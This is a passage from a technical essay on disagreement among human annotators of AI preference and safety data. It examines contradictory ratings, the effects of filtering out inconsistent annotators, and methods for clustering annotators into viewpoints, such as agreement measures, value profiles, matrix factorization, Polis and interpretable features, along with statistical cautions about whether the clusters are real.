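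Survey researchers look for such differences by testing for differential item functioning. They match people from two groups who have the same overall tendency, $\theta$, and check whether those people still answer a particular item differently. If $Y=1$ means choosing the more supportive answer and $g$ is the group, the item functions the same way in both groups when

$$P(Y=1 \mid \theta, g=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \theta, g=2)$$

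Suppose annotators in two countries choose between supportive and informative answers, and the developer compares annotators from each country who chose the supportive answer equally often overall. If those in one country chose it 70% of the time on medical prompts and those in the other 30%, the medical prompts function differently for the two groups. Interviews could then show whether the groups interpret "helpful" differently on those prompts or want different things from medical answers.

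If everyone in one country reads "helpful" as "supportive" on every prompt, this method misses the difference, because their overall tendency shifts too and matching hides it. A more direct approach is to ask the same people which answer is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive. If they agree on all three but disagreed about which was more helpful, the word "helpful" caused the disagreement. If they still disagree about which they would rather receive, they want different things, even if they also read "helpful" differently.

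### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the responses with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

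A pair of very similar items counted as inconsistent if one person rated them at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and they came from 103 people. In PluriHarms, all 14 candidate pairs were inconsistent, but that figure means little because about 100 people rated each pair and one large gap seems to have been enough to make a pair count.

The researchers then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted these by hand:

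| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

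These percentages describe only large contradictions. All 44 cases had a gap of at least 15 points, so the table can't show how often annotators in general lack an opinion. The sorting was also partly circular, because the researchers classified a contradiction as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges were put in that category.

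Kirk and colleagues provide a better base rate, though from only 44 other cases, which they didn't select by the size of the gap. In each case, one person rated identical responses to an opening prompt, usually because two related models gave the same reply. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people rated the same response to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average. One person's imprecision with the slider therefore explains little of the disagreement between people.

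But most of these people rated identical replies within a single conversation, so the small differences don't show that their opinions were stable over time. The 44 large contradictions may have the same limitation, because after the opening turn PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model at each step, and the two were probably sometimes identical. Several published examples clearly come from later turns, such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice".

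Someone who scores two identical replies 100 and 50 in one sitting probably hasn't changed their mind. They may have felt obliged to pick a winner, or never moved the second slider. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started at the midpoint. These cases are therefore weak evidence about non-attitudes, because detecting those requires repeat ratings on separate occasions.

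PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it includes three pairs of prompts that differ in wording and that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. The clearest case is a pair of requests for instructions to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The average harm rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The shift in the average suggests that the wording moved many people's ratings in the same direction.

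A pair about finding security flaws in an app is less convincing. Although 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, the differences canceled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The prompts also aren't quite equivalent, because one includes "without exploiting them" and the other includes "detailed steps". Without exact repeats, there is no way to tell how much of the 22% is ordinary noise.

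### Noise or a permissive viewpoint

If inconsistent labels are noise, a developer might remove the annotators who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do to harm ratings in PluriHarms, using a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings within the theme, $V_{\text{theme}}$, by the average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings, $V_{\text{random}}$:

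$$\text{ratio} = \frac{V_{\text{theme}}}{V_{\text{random}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do across random prompts.

Less consistent annotators, who had higher ratios, tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap.

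The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, based on simulated panels of five annotators. In its appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flip when the panels are drawn from only the more consistent half of annotators instead of all of them, and 11 (7%) flip when they are drawn from only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but a developer who filters out the less consistent annotators would see only the 11% change.

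Filtering may remove careless answers, or it may remove people who sincerely think fewer prompts are harmful. In the second case, the model would become stricter without anyone deciding it should. Developers can't use the ratio to tell which is happening, because it measures variation between different prompts, not contradictions about the same one.

Suppose prompts range in severity from 0 to 100. Half belong to a mild theme, spread evenly from 0 to 50, and half to a risky theme, spread evenly from 50 to 100. A strict annotator rates every prompt above 50 as 100 and the rest as 0. A permissive annotator does the same but uses a cutoff of 75. Each would repeat their own ratings exactly if asked again.

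In the risky theme, the strict annotator gives every prompt 100, so the variance and the ratio are both 0. The permissive annotator gives half of the prompts 100 and half 0, which is a variance of 2,500. That annotator's variance across all prompts is 1,875, so the ratio is 1.33, and the permissive annotator looks more erratic than someone answering at random. In the mild theme, both annotators have a ratio of 0. An annotator who drew the line at 25 would have a high ratio there instead, so the size and direction of the effect in real data depend on the mix of prompts.

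Other results from PluriHarms suggest that at least some permissiveness is systematic. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm ratings, while those with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ones. These traits and a few others explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Adapting safety models to individual annotators also improved predictions of their ratings, which wouldn't happen if the differences between people were pure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no link between traits and inconsistency, but their result is weak evidence against a permissive viewpoint because the traits barely predict the ratings either.

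The best way to tell whether the filter removes a real viewpoint or noise would be to have the annotators rate some of the same prompts again a few weeks later. If people with high ratios repeat their low ratings, they hold a permissive view that filtering would remove. If their ratings vary between the two rounds, the filter is removing noise.

The existing data could also help, because everyone rated all 150 prompts. Random answers pull a person's average toward the middle of the scale, which raises ratings of harmless prompts and lowers ratings of dangerous ones. A permissive view lowers ratings of borderline prompts but leaves harmless ones near zero. People who share such a view should also agree on which prompts are worst, unlike people answering at random.

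The answer may be a mixture, with some annotators holding a permissive view but applying it carelessly. A developer could then keep these annotators in the data and give less weight to the answers on which they contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

### Objections to the argument about non-attitudes

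Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the contradictory ratings in PluriHarms, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining annotators rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. Their data further support this. Only 5% of annotators rated a harmless pair of questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor pair, and general inattention should have affected both pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention wouldn't produce different types of contradiction for different content in PRISM, but this is less persuasive because they used the content to assign the types.

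Another objection is that models trained with RLHF work well, so the data must be good enough. The researchers suggest that the bad labels may be harmless in typical use, that models may learn robust patterns despite them, or that human evaluations of the finished models may contain the same errors. They don't claim to know which explanation is right, and they concede that no one yet knows how common non-attitudes are or how they affect trained models.

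They accept that better noise models might solve the problem, but only if the models represent systematic effects of wording and task design, which don't cancel out when averaged. They admit that their framework also makes assumptions, but consider it a weaker assumption that some answers are invalid than that all of them are valid. They calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Although more training now uses tasks with checkable answers, they argue that human preferences remain necessary wherever people disagree about what is right.

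### Choosing between two acceptable answers

Even people with settled opinions can produce misleading labels when they have to choose between two answers they would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this forced choice in a study of 20 Malaysians. Each of 107 prompts, on subjects such as religion, language and work, came with responses from three language models. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked.

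On 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. When the researchers required all three to accept a response, the number fell to 23 prompts (21.5%). They argue that choosing a single winner discards responses that are valid from different perspectives. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

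The 79.4% is weaker evidence for distinct perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses independently at the observed rates, about 81% of prompts would have passed the same test. The responses were supposed to agree, disagree or take a balanced position, but they sometimes converged on cautious answers, which makes it easier to accept several. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

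For forced comparisons, the individual judgments are more useful than the 79.4%. Participants accepted all three responses in 85 of 321 judgments, two in 140, one in 90 and none in 6. From these counts we can work out what they would have faced if they had compared the responses two at a time:

| The participant accepts | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both responses | 41% |
| Only one | 48% |
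| Neither | 11% |

Suppose people flip a coin when they find both responses acceptable or neither, and that their judgments are independent. Two people would then disagree about half of the comparisons, but they would each find their own choice acceptable and the other's unacceptable in only about 11% of all comparisons. More than three-quarters of the disagreements would involve at least one person who had flipped a coin.

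The real share is probably lower, because someone can accept two answers and still strongly prefer one. Repeating the comparisons would reveal random choices between acceptable answers, but not choices made with a consistent tie-breaker. People who accept both answers but always pick the shorter one would look as consistent as people who find long answers unacceptable, and the two groups could end up in the same cluster.

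A developer can separate tolerable disagreements from serious ones by asking annotators whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. If two clusters of annotators choose opposite answers but mostly accept each other's choices, one model could serve both reasonably well. If each finds the other's choice unacceptable, a single answer will fail one of them.

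## Clustering annotators by the labels they have already given

A developer who has labels but no Q sorts can still look for viewpoints by grouping annotators who give similar labels. This is straightforward if everyone has judged the same items, but in most feedback data they haven't, so the methods differ mainly in how they compare annotators who have judged different items.

### Grouping people who agree with one another

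The most direct approach measures how often each pair of annotators agrees. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this in five steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item, leaving a cell empty if that person didn't label that item.
2. For each pair of annotators, find the items both labeled and calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.
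3. Subtract kappa from 1 to get the distance between the two people.
4. Group the annotators with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to the center of its own cluster.
5. Take the majority label within each cluster, and train on the clusters' labels instead of the overall majority's.

If two people agree on a share $p_o$ of items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

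$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two people who each call 90% of texts harmless would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 85% of the time, their kappa is only 0.17. For comparisons with the answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%. Two members of the same camp in the earlier 58% example agree 82% of the time, so their kappa is 0.64, while members of opposite camps have a kappa of −0.64.

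Belay and colleagues worked with 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In 25 of the datasets, the same three to five people labeled every text, so they treated each person as a cluster. They clustered annotators only in the other 15, which had 4 to 82 annotators each.

Models trained on the majority label averaged 53 out of 100 across those 15 datasets on macro F1, a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Models of individual annotators averaged 52 to 57, and models of clusters averaged 61 to 65, depending on how the researchers combined the models' outputs.

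Part of this gain comes from baselines that failed to train. In three of the 15 datasets, the majority-label model scored almost exactly what it would get by always giving the most common answer. In the English hate-speech data, for example, about 90% of texts are not hateful, so a model that never answered "hateful" would score about 47, and the majority-label model scored 47.4. Without those three datasets, the average advantage of clustering over the majority label falls from 9–12 points to 4–6.

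Group models outperform individual models partly because each has more training data. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 annotators labeled 46% of the texts and another labeled 4%. Pooling annotators into any three groups, even random ones, would increase the average amount of data per model.

The study also provides little evidence of how many viewpoints the annotators held. The researchers set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels that any text had, which was five in one dataset and three in the rest. The number of people paid to label each text is unrelated to how many viewpoints exist. They said they did this so that every text would have a label from at least one cluster, but any number of clusters would achieve that. In the Pidgin data, one of the three clusters had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts, so at most 11% of the texts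 had labels from all three.

The scoring is a more serious limitation. The researchers took a majority vote among the cluster models and compared the result with the majority label. Even if one model predicted a minority cluster's labels perfectly, this would not improve the score whenever the other two models outvoted it. The gains are therefore evidence that clustering helps predict the majority label, not that the clusters hold different views.

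### Annotators who share no items

Kappa is undefined for two annotators who labeled no items in common, a case Belay and colleagues leave to future research. This case occurs in EXIST 2024, a collection of tweets labeled as sexist or not. Its 348 English-language annotators worked in 58 groups of six, and each group labeled its own set of about 57 tweets.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, got around this by summarizing each annotator in three numbers. These were how often the person answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority of their group, and the entropy of their answers, which measures how evenly they split between yes and no. K-means on these numbers gave three clusters:

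| Cluster | People | Average share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 22% |
| 2 | 224 | 44% |
| 3 | 49 | 64% |

This approach needs no overlap, but it discards most of what the labels contain. Two people who both flag 44% of tweets could flag completely different ones and still look identical on this measure. The entropy adds no information because it is determined by the share of yes answers. The clusters therefore seem to divide people along a scale from lenient to strict. Each person's share also has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, so people near a boundary could easily move to the next cluster if they labeled another batch.

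To choose the number of clusters, the researchers used the silhouette score. If $a$ is a person's average distance to others in their cluster, and $b$ is their average distance to people in the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. For English, the average score was highest with three clusters (0.43). For Spanish, it was highest with two (0.47, against 0.35 for three), but the researchers still used three. Two clusters had put people who flagged 7% of tweets together with people who flagged 89%. Using three makes sense for separating strict annotators from lenient ones, but it is not evidence that three groups exist.

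When annotators choose between two responses, there is no rate of yes answers to group them by, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. A developer could instead record how often each person picks the longer answer, the more cautious one or the one with a list, but this requires knowing in advance which features matter.

### Describing each annotator's values in words

Sorensen and colleagues compare people through value profiles, which are short descriptions of the values that would explain someone's ratings. Their clustering algorithm works as follows:

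1. A language model reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a profile.
2. A second language model learns to predict how someone with a given profile would rate an item.
3. The researchers draw 100 profiles at random as candidates. For every item and every candidate, the second model gives the probability of each possible rating.
4. For each rater, they calculate how badly each candidate predicts that person's actual ratings.
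5. They search for the two, four or eight candidates that predict everyone best when each rater is matched with the closest one. Each chosen profile then defines a cluster.

If $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of item $x_j$, the loss from assigning that rater to profile $v$ is

$$L(i,v) = -\sum_j \ln p(y_{ij} \mid x_j, v)$$

and the algorithm looks for the set of profiles $C$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \min_{v \in C} L(i,v)$$

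There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100, so the algorithm doesn't try them all. It starts with one set and replaces one profile at a time with the best alternative, until no replacement helps. The result can depend on the starting set, so a developer should run it from several different ones.

Two people can join the same cluster even if they haven't judged any of the same items. Suppose Ana and Ben each judged three comparisons, with none in common. A profile about wanting warnings gives each of their actual choices an 80% probability, and a profile about wanting short answers gives each 40%. Each person's loss is 3 × 0.22 = 0.67 under the first profile and 3 × 0.92 = 2.75 under the second, so both join the first profile's cluster.

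Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the clusters improved predictions of new people's ratings, compared with showing the second model each person's own past ratings. Two clusters gave 60% of the improvement that past ratings gave in the DICES toxicity ratings and 51% in the OpinionQA survey. With eight clusters, predictions in both datasets were roughly as good as with an individual profile for each rater. This suggests that most raters in these datasets follow one of a few patterns.

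The hate-speech and ValuePrism data were harder to group, although clustering still kept at least 20% of the improvement. ValuePrism's 4,500 "people" in the earlier table of datasets are really values, rights and duties, each of which the researchers treated as a rater, so it isn't surprising that a few clusters couldn't cover them. The researchers couldn't tell whether opinions in the hate-speech data were more varied or the algorithm had missed the best groups. That dataset also had only about a tenth as many ratings per person as DICES, which left less information for assigning people to clusters.

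When the DICES annotators are split into two clusters, one is described as highly tolerant of offensive language and the other as sensitive to potential harm, so the clusters may again differ along a scale from lenient to strict. With four clusters, the descriptions include a more distinctive idea, that context and intent matter.

In PRISM's chat preferences, annotators in one cluster like simple answers, while those in another like nuanced and comprehensive ones. This resembles the difference between the two factors in the invented Q study. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that results from such a small dataset are noisy, so there is little evidence yet that the method works on comparisons.

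Several sets of values could explain the same ratings, so the language model that writes the profiles may infer the wrong one. Profiles by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions in all four large datasets, but profiles by two smaller models didn't improve them in DICES.

The candidate profiles don't have to come from a language model. A developer who later runs a Q study could turn each factor into a profile and add it to the 100 candidates. If the algorithm selects those profiles over the others, the factors describe both how people sort statements and how they label.

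### Clusters compared with demographic groups

For three datasets, Sorensen and colleagues compared their clusters with the demographic question that predicted ratings best:

| Dataset | Best demographic question | Profile clusters that predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | Country | 2 |
| Hate speech | Religiosity | 4 |
| OpinionQA | Political ideology | 4 |

The clusters had an advantage because assigning someone to a cluster uses some of their past ratings, while assigning them to a demographic group uses only one survey answer. But a developer with a labeled dataset already has those ratings, so the comparison still reflects the choice they face.

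Demographics matter more for some tasks than for others. In OpinionQA, the algorithm grouped people largely by political ideology, even though it had no access to that information. One cluster contained almost only conservatives, and another was mostly liberal. All the demographic answers combined also predicted OpinionQA answers better than individual value profiles did. In DICES, by contrast, the four clusters were spread almost evenly across every recorded demographic group.

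Mohammadi and colleagues also found no significant association between their English clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. This is limited evidence that demographics are irrelevant to views of sexism, because the clusters mostly reflect how often people label tweets sexist. Two demographic groups could label equally many tweets sexist but object to different things.

### Factorizing a mostly empty table

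Recommendation systems face a similar problem, because most customers have rated only a few films. A common solution is matrix factorization, which gives each person and each item a few numbers and uses them to predict the ratings. For person $u$ and item $n$, a typical version predicts

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how positively the person tends to rate items, and $i_n$ is how much people like the item. The last term is high when the person's factors $f_u$ match the item's factors $f_n$. Fitting minimizes the error on only the existing ratings, plus a penalty for extreme parameter values. A developer can then cluster people by $f_u$.

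Because $i_u$ accounts for each annotator's strictness, these clusters should reflect which items people favor, not how often they say yes. The method can compare two people who share no items, as long as other annotators link them. It can't in data like EXIST, where nothing links the groups of six annotators. Reversing the signs of all the factors within one group would leave every prediction unchanged, so people in different groups could look similar or opposite by accident.

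*Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (Kovashka and Grauman, 2015) used factorization to find groups of people who understand a word differently. For shoes, "open" could mean open at the toe, at the heel or both. For each of 12 words, including "open" for shoes and "cluttered" for rooms, about 195 workers each labeled 50 images out of 250 to 1,000, which filled 5% to 20% of the table of workers and images. The researchers factorized this table, clustered the workers by their factors, and trained an image classifier for each cluster.

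The clusters matched the explanations that workers gave for some of their labels, and they predicted workers' labels better than a single shared model or a separate model for each person. This is good evidence that sparse labels can reveal groups. But the researchers chose words likely to have several meanings, and they gave everyone the same dictionary definition so that differences would come from interpretation rather than taste. In preference data, the same method could just as easily find groups that interpret "helpful" differently as groups with different values.

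The number of labels per person limits how well annotators can be clustered. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the factorization behind a Twitter program, now called Community Notes, in which users rate each other's fact-checking notes. In the early data, the median rater had rated 8 notes and the median note had 4 ratings. The paper calls the resulting estimates "noisy and under-determined". After filtering, 3,261 raters remained, with a median of 22 ratings each.

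*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used 200 factors per rater and compared pairs of people who had rated at least five of the same notes. The similarities had two peaks, which the study interprets as a sign of distinct groups. Whether two peaks are evidence of distinct groups depends on how similarity is measured. A common measure compares only the directions of two people's factors. If people differ mainly along one continuous scale, this measure rates people on the same side as nearly identical and people on opposite sides as nearly opposite, so two peaks appear even when there is no gap between groups.

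Ordinary factorization fails when each comparison has only one label. The model can then fit that label by adjusting the comparison's numbers, whatever the annotator is like, so the label provides no information about the annotator. More recent models avoid this by calculating the comparison's numbers from its text. According to *Beyond Consensus*, these models can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. Their main drawback for finding viewpoints is that nobody can interpret the numbers they assign to people.

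### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis is an open-source website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. Taiwan used it to deliberate on regulating Uber, and Anthropic used it to collect principles for a chatbot in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it groups participants:

1. Record each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0.
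2. Fill each missing vote with the average of the votes on that statement, and drop anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
3. Use principal components analysis to reduce each person's votes to two coordinates.
4. Move people who voted on few statements away from the center.
5. Divide people into 100 small clusters with k-means, then combine these into two to five larger groups. The silhouette score determines how many.

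This closely resembles the analysis in a Q study, but Polis collects votes instead of rankings, so it doesn't make people choose between statements they like. It does let participants add statements that the organizers forgot.

The second step creates a problem for sparse data, because someone with many filled-in votes looks like the average participant. If a person votes on a random quarter of the statements, they will end up about a quarter as far from the center as they would have with a full set of votes. The fourth step multiplies their position by

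$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C_p}}$$

where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is how many the person voted on. This doubles the distance, so the person is still only half as far out as they should be. Small and colleagues tried a full correction, but it exaggerated people's positions when they had cast only a few votes.

With typical preference data, the distortion would be much worse. An annotator who judged 50 of 10,000 comparisons would end up only about 7% as far from the center as they should be. If each comparison had one annotator, that person's choice would also be the average, so step 2 would copy it to everyone else and all the annotators would look identical. But the method suits a block of comparisons that everyone has judged, because there are almost no votes to fill in.

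Polis also can't find just one group, since it considers only two to five. The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, acknowledges on its *Opinion Groups* page that there is no single right way to find groups and that k-means can detect only limited kinds of patterns. It keeps k-means because the results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

To describe a group it has found, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with each statement, then divides this by the probability for everyone else. A developer could calculate the same ratio for comparisons to find the ones that best characterize each cluster.

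Polis looks for common ground by multiplying together each group's probability of agreeing with a statement. Suppose 90% of a group of 100 people and 20% of a group of 10 agree with one statement, and 60% of both groups agree with another. The first statement has more support overall, at 84% against 60%, but Polis ranks the second higher because its product is 0.36, compared with 0.18 for the first.

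### Finding readable features in comparisons

Several of these methods can show that two people differ without showing what they differ about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start with the differences between responses instead:

1. Convert both responses in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
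2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each comparison.
3. Have a language model name each feature from examples, and drop any feature whose name doesn't match its behavior on other comparisons.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

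Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had also written explanations, and at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The strongest preference in data from LMArena, the site where visitors compare chatbots, is against refusals, which lower a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. The comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest typically paired a correct refusal of a toxic request with an unsafe answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators leaned the other way, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Developers often combine such datasets, which merges the two preferences just as pooling annotators does.

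LMArena visitors write their own prompts, so votes on refusals come mostly from people who have just asked for something a chatbot might refuse. Other visitors might prefer the refusal, but they rarely see one. We therefore can't conclude from these votes that most LMArena users want unsafe answers.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the new labels scored 46%, up from 9%, with no clear loss on other tests. Reversing labels is an effective repair if the preference shouldn't count, but the developer has to decide whether it should.

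Feature names can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A developer who read only the feature names might wrongly infer a viewpoint that opposes environmentalism.

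To see how annotators differ, the researchers gave each person their own weight for each feature. In their model, annotator $a$'s weight for feature $j$ comes from a bell curve:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

The average weight is $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ measures how much the weight varies from person to person. The most divisive feature in Community Alignment was writing in paragraphs instead of lists, with a $\tau$ of 0.42. The next highest $\tau$ was 0.22. Most people preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

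Those 18% may not be a distinct group. A single-peaked bell curve centered at −0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.42 also has 18% of its area above zero. The model assumes that people differ by degree, so it can't show whether they form distinct groups. A developer who wants to look for groups could estimate each person's weights separately and cluster those.

This takes a fair number of labels. With $n$ comparisons, the standard error of one person's weight is at best about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so the share of the variation in estimated weights that reflects real differences is at most about

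$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 4/n}$$

At Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per person, this figure is 75% for paragraphs but 45% for the next feature. With six comparisons per person, as in the processed PRISM data, it is 21% even for paragraphs.

Individual weights also improved predictions only slightly. After the model used 16 conversations to learn one person's weight for paragraphs, its accuracy measure for that person's other choices rose by 1.1%. But the developer can choose which features to adapt. Giving people their preferred format carries little risk, while adapting to their politics could create an echo chamber.

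As in a Q study, people can express only the differences that the material allows. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses vary more in content and came from one model that researchers had asked for diverse values. Clusters from the two datasets could therefore look very different even if the same people had labeled both. The first three steps don't use any labels, so a developer can check which differences a set of responses would let annotators express before paying them.

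### Recovering each annotator's safety rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) model each annotator separately, using readable features. They compile a list of concepts, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject, and use software to mark which ones appear in each conversation. They then fit a simple model, called an annotator policy model, to each person's labels. One version is a short list of rules, each combining a few concepts. It labels a conversation unsafe if any rule applies.

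The researchers first tested this on annotators whose rules they knew. They instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one role and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. When five language models labeled without such instructions, the policy models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of their new labels, depending on the annotator and the type of policy model.

They then applied the method to a version of DICES in which 123 people each labeled the same 350 conversations. Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some misread the instructions and labeled conversations unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot responded safely. A developer who clustered the labels could easily mistake these people for a group with a strict viewpoint. Policy models let a developer find such errors and ask for new labels before clustering.

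Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover these cases. The objections could reflect a real difference in values, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that their method shows what people disagree about without explaining why they disagree.

The researchers also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group and to the overall majority label. Most of the group models had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe. For example, college-educated annotators objected to a response suggesting tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, while annotators with less education accepted it. A model trained on majority votes would not learn these objections.

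The individual rules are weak evidence about the groups. The college-educated group's rule combines four concepts, and the paper illustrates it with a single conversation, so the rule could easily be a coincidence. The groups are also demographic, although a developer could fit the same models to clusters of annotators.

By design, these models contain only reasons to call something unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding smaller groups' rules to the majority's so that the final model covers everyone's concerns. Adding rules can only make the model stricter, so a minority with a more permissive view, which some annotators in PluriHarms may hold, would have no influence on the result.

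### Matching the method to the data

For a typical chat dataset, which has comparisons and annotator IDs but little overlap in what annotators labelled, readable features are probably the best method to try first. They need no shared comparisons, and they show what separates people. Value profiles are a useful second method because they don't rely on the same features. If the developer can bring annotators back to label a common set of comparisons, pairwise agreement and the Polis method become practical and cost much less to run.

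The numbers of labels in the table are rough guides from the studies and calculations above, not firm thresholds.

| Method | Complete or sparse data | Ratings or comparisons | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Complete, or sparse with many shared items per pair | Either | Many: about 60 shared comparisons if 30% of them divide the camps |
| Summaries such as the share of yes answers | Either, even with no overlap | Ratings; comparisons need features such as length | About 50 |
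| Value profiles | Either, even with no overlap | Either, but with little evidence for comparisons | Best results with 70 to 400 |
| Matrix factorization | Sparse, with several labels per item and annotators who link the groups | Either, if people judge the same items | At least 20, preferably 50 |
| Polis | Complete or nearly so | Agree or disagree votes; comparisons from a common block | At least 7, and most of the items |
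| Readable features with individual weights | Either, even with no overlap | Comparisons | About 70 for the most divisive feature, more for others |
| Annotator policy models | Either, but complete data makes people easier to compare | Safe or unsafe labels | Hundreds: 350 in DICES |

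## Testing whether the clusters are real

Clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data contains no groups. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) points out that these algorithms can produce any number of clusters a user asks for. A developer therefore needs to know what the same algorithm would return if annotators differed only by chance, or only in degree.

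### What cutting a bell curve explains

Suppose annotators differ in one trait, such as how much they like long answers, and the trait follows a normal distribution, which has a single peak and no gaps. An algorithm looking for two clusters will cut the distribution at its mean. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average of each half is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$, from the overall mean. The two "clusters" therefore explain

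$$\frac{(\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi})^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 64\%$$

of the variance, even though no groups exist. The best cut into four slices explains 88%, and the best cut into eight explains 97%.

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this result for people who differ in many ways. If $\lambda_1$ is the variance in the direction in which people differ most, and $\sum\lambda_i$ is the total variance, the best cut into two explains

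$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

For example, if 40% of the variance lies in the main direction, two clusters will explain about 25% of the total.

In Sorensen and colleagues' value-profile results, two clusters gave 60% of the available improvement in one dataset and 51% in another, and eight clusters gave nearly all of it. Dividing a single scale into slices would produce much the same pattern. The comparison is rough because Sorensen and colleagues measured predictive information instead of variance. The two measures nearly agree when a trait slightly changes the probability of each answer, but they can differ considerably when its effect is strong.

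### How many factors to keep

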